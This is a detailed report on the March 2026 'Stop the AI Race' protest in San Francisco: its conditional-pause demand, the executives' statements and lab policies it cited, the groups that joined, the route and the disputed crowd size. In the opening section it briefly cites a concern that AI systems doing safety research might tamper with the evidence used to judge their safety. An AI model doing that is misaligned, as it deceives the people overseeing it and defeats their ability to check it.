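# Participants and reception of the March 2026 Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco

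## AI protests before March 2026 and the demand for a conditional pause

Stop the AI Race was a protest march in San Francisco on Saturday 21 March 2026. Participants estimated that between 150 and 200 people walked from Anthropic's offices to those of OpenAI and xAI, three companies that build some of the world's most capable AI systems. The organisers, a group of the same name, wanted each company's chief executive to promise publicly to pause frontier AI development if every other major lab did the same. The group's founder, Michaël Trazzi, had asked Google DeepMind for that promise six months earlier, during a hunger strike.

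Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Much of the fear about it concerns AI that automates AI research. If a model can write the code and run the experiments for its successor, each generation speeds up the next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this loop at Davos in January 2026 and, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, said that some of his engineers no longer wrote code themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules on safeguards, gives two reasons for concern. Faster progress could bring on every other threat, such as help with building weapons, before anyone has prepared for it. AI systems might also by then be doing much of the research people use to judge whether AI is safe, and be able to tamper with the evidence.

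### From the open letter to the hunger strikes

Calls for a halt first reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, including Elon Musk (Morgan, 2026). The institute later counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

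The labs did not pause, and Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all declined to sign. Hassabis later said that a pause by the signatories alone would have been useless, because the whole world, including China, would have to stop and someone would have to monitor it. The 2026 demand appears to address both objections.

Protest groups formed after the letter, including PauseAI, which uses only lawful means, and Stop AI, which has used civil disobedience. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, left the group in August 2025. On 1 September, aged 45, he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office on Howard Street in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. That day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). The strike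 lasted 30 days.

Trazzi began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office some days after Reichstadter began his. Another protester, Denys Sheremet, fasted beside him. Trazzi was then 29 and a former AI safety researcher from Saint-Cloud in France, he said in the interview *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025). He had studied computer science and AI in Paris, then moved into media, making a podcast on AI safety, short films and a documentary on American AI policy. His strike lasted about a week. On 11 September he announced that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop, while Sheremet planned to continue.

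By Morgan's account, neither company responded publicly to the strikes. Business Insider, The Verge and others covered them. Trazzi has since said that some DeepMind employees supported the London strike from inside the company, and he made a 22-minute film about the strike.

The demands Reichstadter listed for the San Francisco Standard did not depend on other companies pausing, although the newspaper reported that both he and Trazzi wanted a halt on that condition. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives, to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and to have Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Futurism. Trazzi asked for much less. He wanted Hassabis to state that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies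 agreed to do the same. Trazzi's group brought this smaller request to San Francisco in March 2026, three weeks after a separate march passed OpenAI's London office.

### What the promise would commit a company to

In an early version of its event page, Stop the AI Race (2026) described a "pause in principle". A chief executive would publicly commit the company to stop developing frontier models, but only if every other lab in the world credibly did the same. Until then, the company could go on training models as before. Once the condition was met, work on stronger models would stop everywhere, and independent auditors would check for cheating. The wording covers only development, so a company could presumably keep selling its existing models.

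Neither the early page nor the final one gives a length for the pause or a test for ending it. The early page mentions auditors but doesn't name them. In the final version, Stop the AI Race (2026) left them out and asked each executive a plainer question: "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?"

The demand for a conditional pause differs from one for a unilateral pause, in which one company stops whatever its rivals do. The usual argument against stopping alone is that it lets less careful competitors take the lead. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument doesn't apply to a conditional promise, because the company never has to stop alone. The demand also differs from the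 permanent ban that Stop AI wants. A pause can end, so a lab could agree to one without conceding that nobody should ever build the technology.

If every chief executive promised to pause once the others had paused, they could all keep their promises and continue training indefinitely, each waiting for the rest. A pause would still require someone to set a date for all of them to stop together and find a way to check that they had. But rivals and governments would learn from the promises that a company was willing to make a deal.

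The value of that information depends on what the companies want. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, a newsletter issue on the Davos meeting, described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the same term in July 2026. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing even when all the others stop, so a lab that promised to stop would be promising to act against its own interest. But the executives describe a milder problem, in which each would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, and keeps racing only for fear of stopping alone. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and credible promises can help solve it by easing that fear. The organisers were betting that the executives meant what they said. The novelist Robin Sloan,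 who joined a later march, liked the demand for a related reason. Sloan thought protest movements rarely had an objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

### Why the organisers thought they could win it

The group thought the companies had already come close to promising a conditional pause. Its final event page cited two executives and two company documents as evidence, though some of this evidence is stronger than the rest.

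The best of them is Hassabis's answer at Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to do the same. "I think so," he said. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. It includes his caveat that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The organisers reported his answer fairly, and the early page also mentioned the caveat.

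They also wrote that "public pressure works," implying that the September hunger strike had moved him. The strike may have helped to raise the question, but nothing in his answer suggests that it changed his mind. He said his view came from a long-held hope that scientists would take the last steps towards human-level AI together, in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Wright was unimpressed by the answer, calling it "a pretty easy thing to say" when nobody expected the other players to agree any time soon.

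Amodei's remarks are harder to verify. On the early version of its page, Stop the AI Race wrote that he told a Davos audience he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. In the final version, it wrote that he would "figure something out" if only the two of them were in the race. Neither phrase appears in the World Economic Forum's transcript of the panel the two men shared, though both could come from another appearance that week. The closest passage in the transcript is about chips. Amodei said he wished he had five to ten years, the slower timeline that Hassabis expected, but that the United States had "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between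 himself and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

So Amodei was talking about a slower pace, and he did not mention a halt. More awkwardly for the organisers, his deal with Hassabis presupposed that export controls had already held China back, whereas their condition requires Chinese labs to stop as well. That is the very agreement he had just called very hard to enforce. (Some reports made him sound keener. Transformer quoted him as saying that a slowdown "would be better for the world", a line that belongs to Hassabis in the Forum's transcript. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so the mistake could be on either side.)

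The organisers' third piece of evidence was a clause in OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles that the company first published in April 2018 (Willison 2026). They described it as a commitment to stop competing "if another lab is closer to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the charter's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's promise is narrower than the organisers' description, because it applies only if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would then stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

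The clause therefore applies only if the rival is ahead, close to building AGI, and also safety-conscious, presumably in OpenAI's own judgement. Even then it would not pause development, because OpenAI would help the rival, which might well reach AGI sooner. The clause does show that OpenAI once accepted in writing that a late-stage race could leave too little time for safety, and that it might have to drop out of one. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published five weeks after the march, sets out new principles without the clause. It comes nearer than the clause did to what the marchers wanted in one sentence, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

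The organisers also accused OpenAI of weakening its safety commitments as it restructured into a for-profit corporation. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) offers some support for this, reporting that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. However, this changed a statement of purpose rather than any specific safeguard.

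The last piece of evidence, by contrast, was a reason for urgency. According to the event page, Anthropic had "quietly dropped its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous" in February. This is right in substance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the original 2023 policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Firstpost reported that the company blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the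 company closely thought it had broken its word.

The word "quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic (2026) published a long explanation on the day the new policy took effect, and the Wall Street Journal covered the retreat. But the explanation never uses the word "pause", and a reader who did not know the old policy could finish it without realising that Anthropic had dropped a pause commitment.

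The event page also left out what replaced the old commitment. In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its rivals can make strong safety arguments for their models, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Like the marchers' demand, these promises depend on what other labs do, but they commit Anthropic to something different. If every other lab stopped tomorrow, the first promise would probably apply, and Anthropic could keep building as long as its safety case was good enough. *Open Thread 424* (2026), which announced the march on the blog Astral Codex Ten,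 was about right in saying that Anthropic had expressed interest in a mutual pause but that its new policy stopped short of an explicit commitment.

For Musk, who runs xAI, the organisers offered no evidence at all, although he had signed the 2023 letter.

Google DeepMind was not on the route because, according to Astral Codex Ten, Hassabis had informally agreed in principle to a conditional pause when he spoke at Davos. The organisers wrote that he had "taken the first step" and that it was now the others' turn. This was generous to DeepMind, since Hassabis had said only that he thought he would advocate for a pause under certain conditions, which is less than the public commitment the group was asking of his three rivals. Semafor reported that in July 2026 he went further, calling for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and for a coordinated slowdown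 among the frontier labs if it found major risks.

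## Who marched and what they did on 21 March

Two days before the march, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that he expected a coalition including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Krueger of the non-profit Evitable, and Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He also expected people from PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First, a new campaign whose organisers come from both the left and the Trump movement. Stop AI also came, though he had not listed it.

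Almost none of these groups had the conditional pause as its own goal. Several wanted a treaty or a permanent ban, and others were more worried about how the Pentagon was already using AI than about what AI might become. They did not have to settle these differences to join in asking three executives for a promise that Saturday.

### Groups that wanted AI development to stop

PauseAI's aims were the closest to the organisers' own. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and that the Future of Life Institute's open letter of that March inspired its name. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has local chapters around the world. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, runs a separate organisation, PauseAI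 US, from Berkeley. She vets its volunteers, tightly controls its messages and rules out breaking the law. Its members lobby Congress and rally on Capitol Hill, which Elmore described to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means".

A peaceful march for a pause suited PauseAI well, but the march was aimed at chief executives, whereas PauseAI US looks mainly to legislators. A chief executive's promise is weaker than a law because the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic had just done with its own pause commitment.

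Stop AI began as an offshoot of PauseAI. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They launched Stop AI in 2024, and it has held small demonstrations around the Bay Area since. In November 2025 a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

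In its written proposal, Stop AI calls on governments to permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI, because it expects mass job losses as well as a risk of extinction. SFist (2026) noted in a preview of the march that the marchers wanted a pause, while Stop AI wanted to end the industry. Both would halt the same work, and they conflict only over what happens after the companies have stopped. Until then, someone who wants the ban has little reason to oppose the pause.

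Kirchner disappeared in late 2025 after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Five people now lead the group together. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman in April that Stop AI had taken part in the march and that it concentrates on protests at the labs' San Francisco headquarters. She thought nonviolent organising was especially important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

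MIRI, a Berkeley non-profit, has studied advanced AI for more than two decades. Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, humanity will go extinct. It reached number seven on a New York Times bestseller list, and its title has become shorthand for the people who agree with it. In a newsletter two days before the march, MIRI (2026) announced that Soares planned to speak and several staff planned to attend.

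On its website, MIRI describes an "urgent, international pause on frontier AI development" as the best chance of survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, have proposed an agreement to bring one about. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people could keep using current, safe AI. Because the parties would not trust one another, the proposal relies heavily on verification, which the marchers' demand did not provide for. MIRI would therefore presumably value promises from three executives mainly as a sign to governments that the companies would not fight an agreement.

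MIRI also asks supporters to write to their representatives and to pledge to join a march in Washington, which will happen only if 100,000 others pledge. Like the pledge the San Francisco marchers wanted from the executives, this one doesn't require anyone to act alone.

Krueger's *AI is not inevitable*, an essay announcing Evitable, goes further than a pause and proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. A conditional pause would leave all the chips in place, and a company could resume training soon after it ended. Krueger argues that his proposal is feasible because AI development depends on concentrated supply chains, enormous investment and government support, all of which governments could use to stop it. He cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. He concedes that nuclear weapons have kept spreading slowly, but he thinks the political will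 could be greater for superintelligence because nobody has built it yet. He says he hasn't heard a better plan, though he doesn't claim to know that this one is the best.

Evitable works mostly on public opinion. In a funding proposal, it described plans to create "media moments" that draw attention to AI risks, and to turn the November 2026 US midterms into a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development should continue. Krueger wrote in his essay that half the battle was making people understand the danger and the other half was showing them they still had power; a march could help with both.

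Krueger is a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal and at Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. He told Canada's parliament that in 2012 he took an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and concluded that they might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He went to study under Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned. But he found that almost nobody was thinking about the question and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. He later initiated a public statement on AI risk that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in 2023.

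### QuitGPT and Humans First

QuitGPT's organisers said the campaign began in response to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The couple had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. The organisers gave this account in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing. They urge people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and they spread the boycott through Instagram posts, a petition and student clubs. A group at Berkeley planned a QuitGPT rave. The organisers want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They claimed four and a half million supporters, counting people who joined through social media as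 well as those who signed the petition.

The organisers also told Psst.org, "we are not an anti-AI movement". That description mostly fitted the people who came to their protest outside OpenAI on 3 March, less than three weeks before the march. OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier, after Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on safeguards against using Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. About three dozen people turned up at short notice, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Most of those the reporter spoke to used AI regularly, some every day. Many had recently left ChatGPT, and several were devoted to Claude, Anthropic's rival chatbot.

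The marchers came for different reasons. Perrin Milliken, who works for a climate non-profit, was worried about the water and electricity that data centres consume. She had not followed the military dispute closely, but it had pushed her to switch to Google's Gemini. River Bellamy, a software engineer, objected most to the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. Rick Girling, a retired teacher of economics and history, was one of the few who avoided AI. He had read a critical history of OpenAI, and he hated the idea that unaccountable billionaires could tell everyone else what to do. An organiser in a cardboard robot mask, who had worked in tech, feared weapons that kill "with no conscience, and no human in the loop".

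Trazzi posted photographs of the protest. Krueger attended and told the other protesters that AI "will kill everybody". He told the reporter he wanted to form a "broad anti-AI coalition", but Platformer doubted that one existed. The protesters shared a dislike of OpenAI and a horror of killer robots, but on most other issues "their politics were all over the place".

QuitGPT's demands hardly overlap with the march's. OpenAI could meet all of QuitGPT's demands and keep training stronger models as fast as it liked. A worldwide pause in frontier development would still let the Pentagon use the models it already had. Someone who fears surveillance might favour a pause because they think stronger models would make surveillance worse, but QuitGPT's demands don't include one.

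The two campaigns also saw Anthropic differently. Many QuitGPT protesters saw it as the company that had stood up to the government. The Stop the AI Race march began outside Anthropic, and its organisers accused the company of abandoning a safety promise. Both views can be right, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped its pause commitment within weeks of each other. Anthropic also did not oppose military AI in principle. Platformer noted that it had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms, and that Amodei's stated objection was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate such weapons.

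Humans First would have made the coalition even stranger. The group went public at the end of February and had already held several town halls, starting in Florida, before Spitfire News attended one in Manhattan in March. One organiser, Joe Allen, voted for Trump and was a correspondent on *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Amy Kremer, who directs the group's work with conservatives, co-founded Women for Trump. Alexander McCoy, who directs its work with the left, said that the fight against the AI companies had brought him "weird bedfellows".

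Humans First asks politicians to refuse money from eleven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and from their biggest investors. It also supported a Florida bill that would stop children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent. These are populist concerns, but the group also has roots in AI safety. An organiser told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated it, and speakers at the Manhattan meeting suggested that AI could outgrow human intelligence and kill everyone.

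Trazzi's coalition included QuitGPT, which began in protest at a donation to Trump's cause, and Humans First, which some of Trump's supporters helped to run. Both want to keep AI companies' money out of politics. It is uncertain whether they met on Howard Street, because the only evidence that Humans First took part is a notice Trazzi wrote before the event. Reports published afterwards name PauseAI and QuitGPT but not Humans First.

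### Who was in the crowd

Krueger got the impression that most marchers thought AI was quite likely to escape human control and kill everyone. He was impressed that they came, because people with that view had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. He wasn't sure what had changed, but he suspected that the timing and branding had helped.

No one surveyed the crowd, and Krueger belongs to the same circle, so he would have recognised its members more readily than he would a newcomer from QuitGPT. The signs support him to some extent. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) reproduced Trazzi's list of four favourites, two of which would have puzzled most passers-by. "Blunt comms on x-risk are good*" (asterisk in the original) supports one side of a dispute among AI safety advocates about how frankly to talk to the public about existential risk. "You wouldn't download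 the torment nexus" combines an old anti-piracy advertisement with an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the machine a science fiction novel warned against. The other two, "Your safety plan will fail" and the pun "Stop the race it's paws-ible", were plainer. However, Trazzi is a former AI safety researcher, so he may have favoured signs with in-jokes when he chose the four.

If Krueger was right, only a minority of the marchers came from the other campaigns, so the turnout was less varied than the coalition's membership.

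According to news reports, the crowd also included former tech workers. Futurism credited this to Firstpost, an Indian news site, and listed "former tech industry workers" alongside researchers and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) gave a very similar list, but with "former AI lab employees" in place of the tech workers. That is a much stronger claim, because very few of San Francisco's many former tech workers have seen how a frontier lab handles safety. Neither outlet named anyone who fitted either description. The looser one might cover Trazzi, or the masked organiser from the 3 March protest if he came.

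No one has publicly identified a current employee of Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI among the marchers, but some may have attended. An employee would have had good reason to keep quiet about it, and Stop the AI Race offered a second sign-up site on its event page for people who wanted to register anonymously.

Futurism reported that Reichstadter took part in the march, half a year after his hunger strike outside Anthropic. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion decision. In December 2025 the San Francisco authorities booked him into the county jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, which were the second stop on the march. He presumably marched independently, because Stop AI has since said, in a post that Goldman quoted, that it removed both of its founders in 2025.

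### From Howard Street to Dolores Park

Under Stop the AI Race's final schedule, marchers would gather at noon outside Anthropic, at 500 Howard Street, and listen to speeches from 1:00. At 1:30 they would walk south to OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, arriving at 2:15 for more speeches. They would leave at 2:45 and reach xAI's office, on 18th Street in the Mission District, at 3:30. After short speeches there, they would celebrate in Dolores Park at 4:00. The early version of the group's page listed no speeches and scheduled food in the park at 3:00.

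Witnesses confirm the route and the order of the stops. Outside Anthropic, Trazzi told a local television station that he feared AI that automates AI research, and said the labs' own chief executives agree the risk is real. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, also reported Trazzi as saying that if every company agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this", though he did not explain how.

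Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, walked the whole route. In an excerpt from his photo-essay on the march, published in *Open Thread 428*, he put the walk to OpenAI at thirty minutes and the walk from there to xAI at forty. The organisers had allowed forty-five minutes for each. Alexander gives no clock times, and the speeches may have used up the time saved. The police let the marchers walk in the street and escorted them, and Alexander found the officers "friendly and professional". The lawful march suited PauseAI, and Stop AI also took part, although Elmore had thrown out its founders for wanting to break the law.

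Krueger thought Fithian's speech was the best of the day. Fithian had come straight from his son's birthday party, and he was visibly moved as he spoke about how his children might have no future. He imagined telling his son, years later, about the grown-ups who had protested so that the boy could grow up too.

Krueger urged people to refuse to accept the unacceptable, in a speech he had written out in advance, which he rarely does. He attacked the idea that AI is inevitable, as he had in the essay that launched Evitable, where he predicted that "it's inevitable" would end up as the only argument left against stopping. A man shouting nearby distracted him at the start, but he thought the speech went fairly well. Soares evidently spoke as planned, because Trazzi listed him in July among the speakers from the previous march.

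Between stops, a man whom Alexander calls only David led the marchers in two counting rhymes. The first, on the numbers one to four, invoked Orwell's warning about the future, and the second, on five to eight, ended with "no AI surveillance state". The second rhyme came from the 3 March protest, where the crowd had paired it with one about not wanting a robot war. David may well have been Krueger, who was at both events. Neither rhyme mentions extinction or a pause. Anyone who heard only the chants would have thought the march was a protest about government surveillance, a concern of QuitGPT's that was prominent relative to the group's likely numbers at the march.

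One marcher started chanting "You will not replace us!", and the others shushed them, probably because white nationalists had chanted the same words in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. Without that association, the words could pass for a complaint about AI taking jobs.

Krueger wrote that there weren't many people about on a Saturday, but that those who saw the march seemed supportive, and some honked or cheered. He was one of the speakers, so he was not a neutral judge of this. Because the march was on a Saturday, many employees of the three companies it addressed would have been at home.

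Krueger estimated that about fifty of the marchers went on to celebrate in Dolores Park. The afternoon was sunny, and many hundreds of people were already there, far more than had marched. Near him, a group of friends were celebrating a birthday by taping a man to a tree and covering him in liquids and powders. Krueger found it hard not to watch, and he began to wonder how many people in the park might join the next march.

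## How many people marched, and whether it was a record

Nobody has published an independent count of the marchers. Police officers escorted them, but no police estimate is public. The available figures come from the organiser, one of his speakers, a television reporter and a podcast host who did not attend.

The lowest and vaguest figure came from Campbell, who covered the march for the local station KGO (ABC7) and wrote that "dozens" of protesters gathered outside Anthropic. Trazzi gave the highest figure, writing on X the next day that "nearly 200 people" had marched. exchange4media reproduced his post, and other outlets repeated one figure or the other.

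Krueger's estimate of about 150 marchers falls between them, but it has to be inferred from his wording. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* (2026), an essay he published two weeks after the march, he remembered celebrating in Dolores Park with "another fifty or so people" from the march "we had just completed, along with another hundred or so others". He may have meant that the other hundred were strangers in the park, but this is less likely because the park was much fuller than that.

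Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, said "maybe 120" people marched. He and his guests argue on the show about whether AI is likely to kill everyone, and in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends* he put the chance of doom at fifty per cent. Shapira was in upstate New York during the march and did not say where he got his number. The fundraising page *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* lists Ori Nagel as the show's producer, and Nagel went to the march.

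### Sign-ups

Stop the AI Race took registrations through the events site Luma, where an early version of its page listed 38 people as going. That version probably dates from February, because the organisers wrote on it that Hassabis had said he was open to their request "last month", and he spoke at Davos in January. On 19 March, Trazzi linked to the page and wrote that "about 140 of us" would be marching. The final version lists 189 people under "Went".

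"Went" is probably the label Luma gives to sign-ups once an event's date has passed, and nothing on the page suggests that anyone checked people in on Howard Street. The true attendance could be higher or lower than 189, because some people who register for a free event don't come and others come without registering. The organisers encouraged the latter by asking people to "bring a friend". There was also an anonymous sign-up page on a site called Partiful, but its total isn't public, and some people may have registered on both sites.

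Such pages can be a poor guide to turnout. Before a march in London three weeks earlier, PauseAI's Luma page at one point listed 92 people as going, but around 300 marched. Many of the others may have registered later or heard about the march from one of the other organisers.

The San Francisco sign-ups are better evidence of when people decided to come. About fifty of the 189 seem to have registered after Trazzi's 19 March post.

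The final sign-up total is also very close to Trazzi's "nearly 200". He had treated sign-ups as a head count in his post of 19 March, and he did so again in July, when he announced that about 200 people would join the next march and linked to its event page. He may have counted the crowd on 21 March and got about the same number, but his post doesn't explain where the figure came from. If he took it from Luma, it isn't evidence of how many people came. Krueger's 150 would then be the best estimate available, though it was also a guess, made from inside the crowd.

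### Joining and leaving

The organisers planned four hours of speeches and walking, and people could join or leave at any point. Someone could go home after the speeches outside Anthropic, before the long walk to OpenAI, and a Mission resident could wait and join near xAI. Nobody recorded how many people arrived late or left early.

Changes in the crowd's size over the afternoon could explain much of the disagreement. Campbell's "dozens" describes the gathering at the first stop, and the crowd may still have been growing when KGO's crew saw it. "Dozens" can technically mean 150 people, but few readers would picture so many. By the end of the afternoon, only about fifty marchers were left to celebrate in the park. A count of everyone who took part at any point would be higher than a count of the crowd at any one moment, so Trazzi and Krueger could both be right.

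Estimates of the London march, on 28 February, differ far more. Lloyd Evans (2026), a Spectator columnist who joined at the start, put the warm-up rally on Pentonville Road at 100 activists in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 people at the march's peak. It also reported a figure of 500 for the whole day from Pull the Plug, one of the organising groups, which included people who came to an assembly afterwards to discuss their fears about AI. These three figures cover different parts of the day, so all of them could be accurate. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer recalled marching with "thousands of other people", which can't be accurate, since even the organisers claimed far fewer.

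### The claim to a record

Trazzi's post on X began, "I organized the biggest AI Safety protest in US History!" Futurism reported his claim without endorsing it. On 19 March, before the march, he had written that it was "shaping to be the biggest US AI Safety protest to date".

Shapira made a broader claim four days after the march in *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban*, a live episode of his show. "There were over 100 people, which is definitely a record for a protest," he said. He recalled that it had "taken two years to go from 40 people to maybe 120" and hoped the numbers would keep growing. The episode's description also calls the protest "record breaking".

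Shapira didn't say which protests he meant. Plenty of protests draw more than 100 people, so he must have meant ones about the dangers of AI, and probably those he knew in San Francisco, where he had protested himself. Trazzi was more careful and limited his claim to AI safety protests in the United States, and the claim needs both limits.

The claim is probably true within those limits, and it doesn't depend much on whose count is right. The best-documented earlier protest was on 21 October 2023, when PauseAI and its allies demonstrated in several countries shortly before the British government's first AI Safety Summit. Elmore (2023) had announced it the day before, in *TOMORROW*, as "the largest AI Safety protest ever", with seven locations in six countries. San Francisco and Boston were the American locations. The protesters mainly wanted governments to stop companies from building superintelligence,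 but they also asked the companies to be "vocal about supporting a pause in principle". Trazzi's group used the phrase "pause in principle" for its own demand more than two years later.

Between 30 and 40 people came to the San Francisco protest, according to an attendee who commented under *TOMORROW*. That is close to the 40 Shapira remembered, though he may have meant a later protest. No count for the Boston protest seems to have survived, but it would have needed at least 80 people for the American total to reach even Shapira's 120 for 2026, and there is no sign that it drew nearly that many. The March 2026 march was therefore probably at least three times the size of the earlier San Francisco protest. Trazzi's claim would be wrong only if a larger American protest about AI safety took place between them, and neither he nor Shapira nor Krueger mentions one.

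The comparison is closer if the 2023 protests in all seven cities are added together. If each had drawn as many people as the one in San Francisco, the total would have been between 210 and 280, more than anyone present estimated for the 2026 march. But San Francisco's was probably one of the bigger protests. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) reports that the largest PauseAI protest in London before the summer of 2025 had fewer than 50 people. In any case, most of the cities were outside the United States, and a total across several countries is a different kind of record from the size of one march.

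The attendee from 2023 also estimated that about 80 per cent of the San Francisco protesters were people he knew in person from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruist and AI alignment circles. He didn't think PauseAI had yet set off an independent protest movement. The 2026 crowd was several times larger, but Krueger had a similar impression of it. He wrote that virtually everyone was there because of a personal connection to someone else who was going, and that flyers had made little difference.

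### London and the word "US"

Without the word "US", the claim would be false on almost any count of the London march. PauseAI (2026) put that march at more than 300 people and called it the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. Its organisers had also predicted the record on their sign-up page. Groups in the movement seem to make a habit of announcing records before the event, and these predictions are fairly likely to come true while crowds are small and growing.

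The London marchers wanted much the same thing. They walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, and PauseAI said they were demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Like Trazzi's group, PauseAI cited Hassabis as the one who had already agreed.

The main doubt is whether the London protest was mainly about AI safety, meaning the risk of AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. PauseAI called it an AI safety protest in the headline of its press release. But Pull the Plug, its main partner, focuses on harms AI is already causing and wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how the technology develops. Many of the people Transformer spoke to had similarly immediate concerns. Several brought up data centres and their water use. Three picture-book authors and illustrators were there because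 AI companies were copying their work, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". One speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

Miller, who runs PauseAI UK and helped to organise the London march, wrote that his group and Pull the Plug were represented in equal numbers. If that was true of the crowd as well as the speakers, about 150 of the 300 London marchers came with the safety campaign. Krueger estimated that the whole San Francisco march was about 150 people and thought most of them feared extinction, so more people with that fear may have marched there than in London. Nobody surveyed either crowd, so a claim to a world record on those grounds would be very shaky, and Trazzi was wise not to make it.

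### Other protests about AI

Krueger claimed a record in the title of his essay, but wrote in a footnote that the march was the largest "AI safety" protest "specifically". He imagined that people with other motives had held larger protests against AI, or against related things such as data centres.

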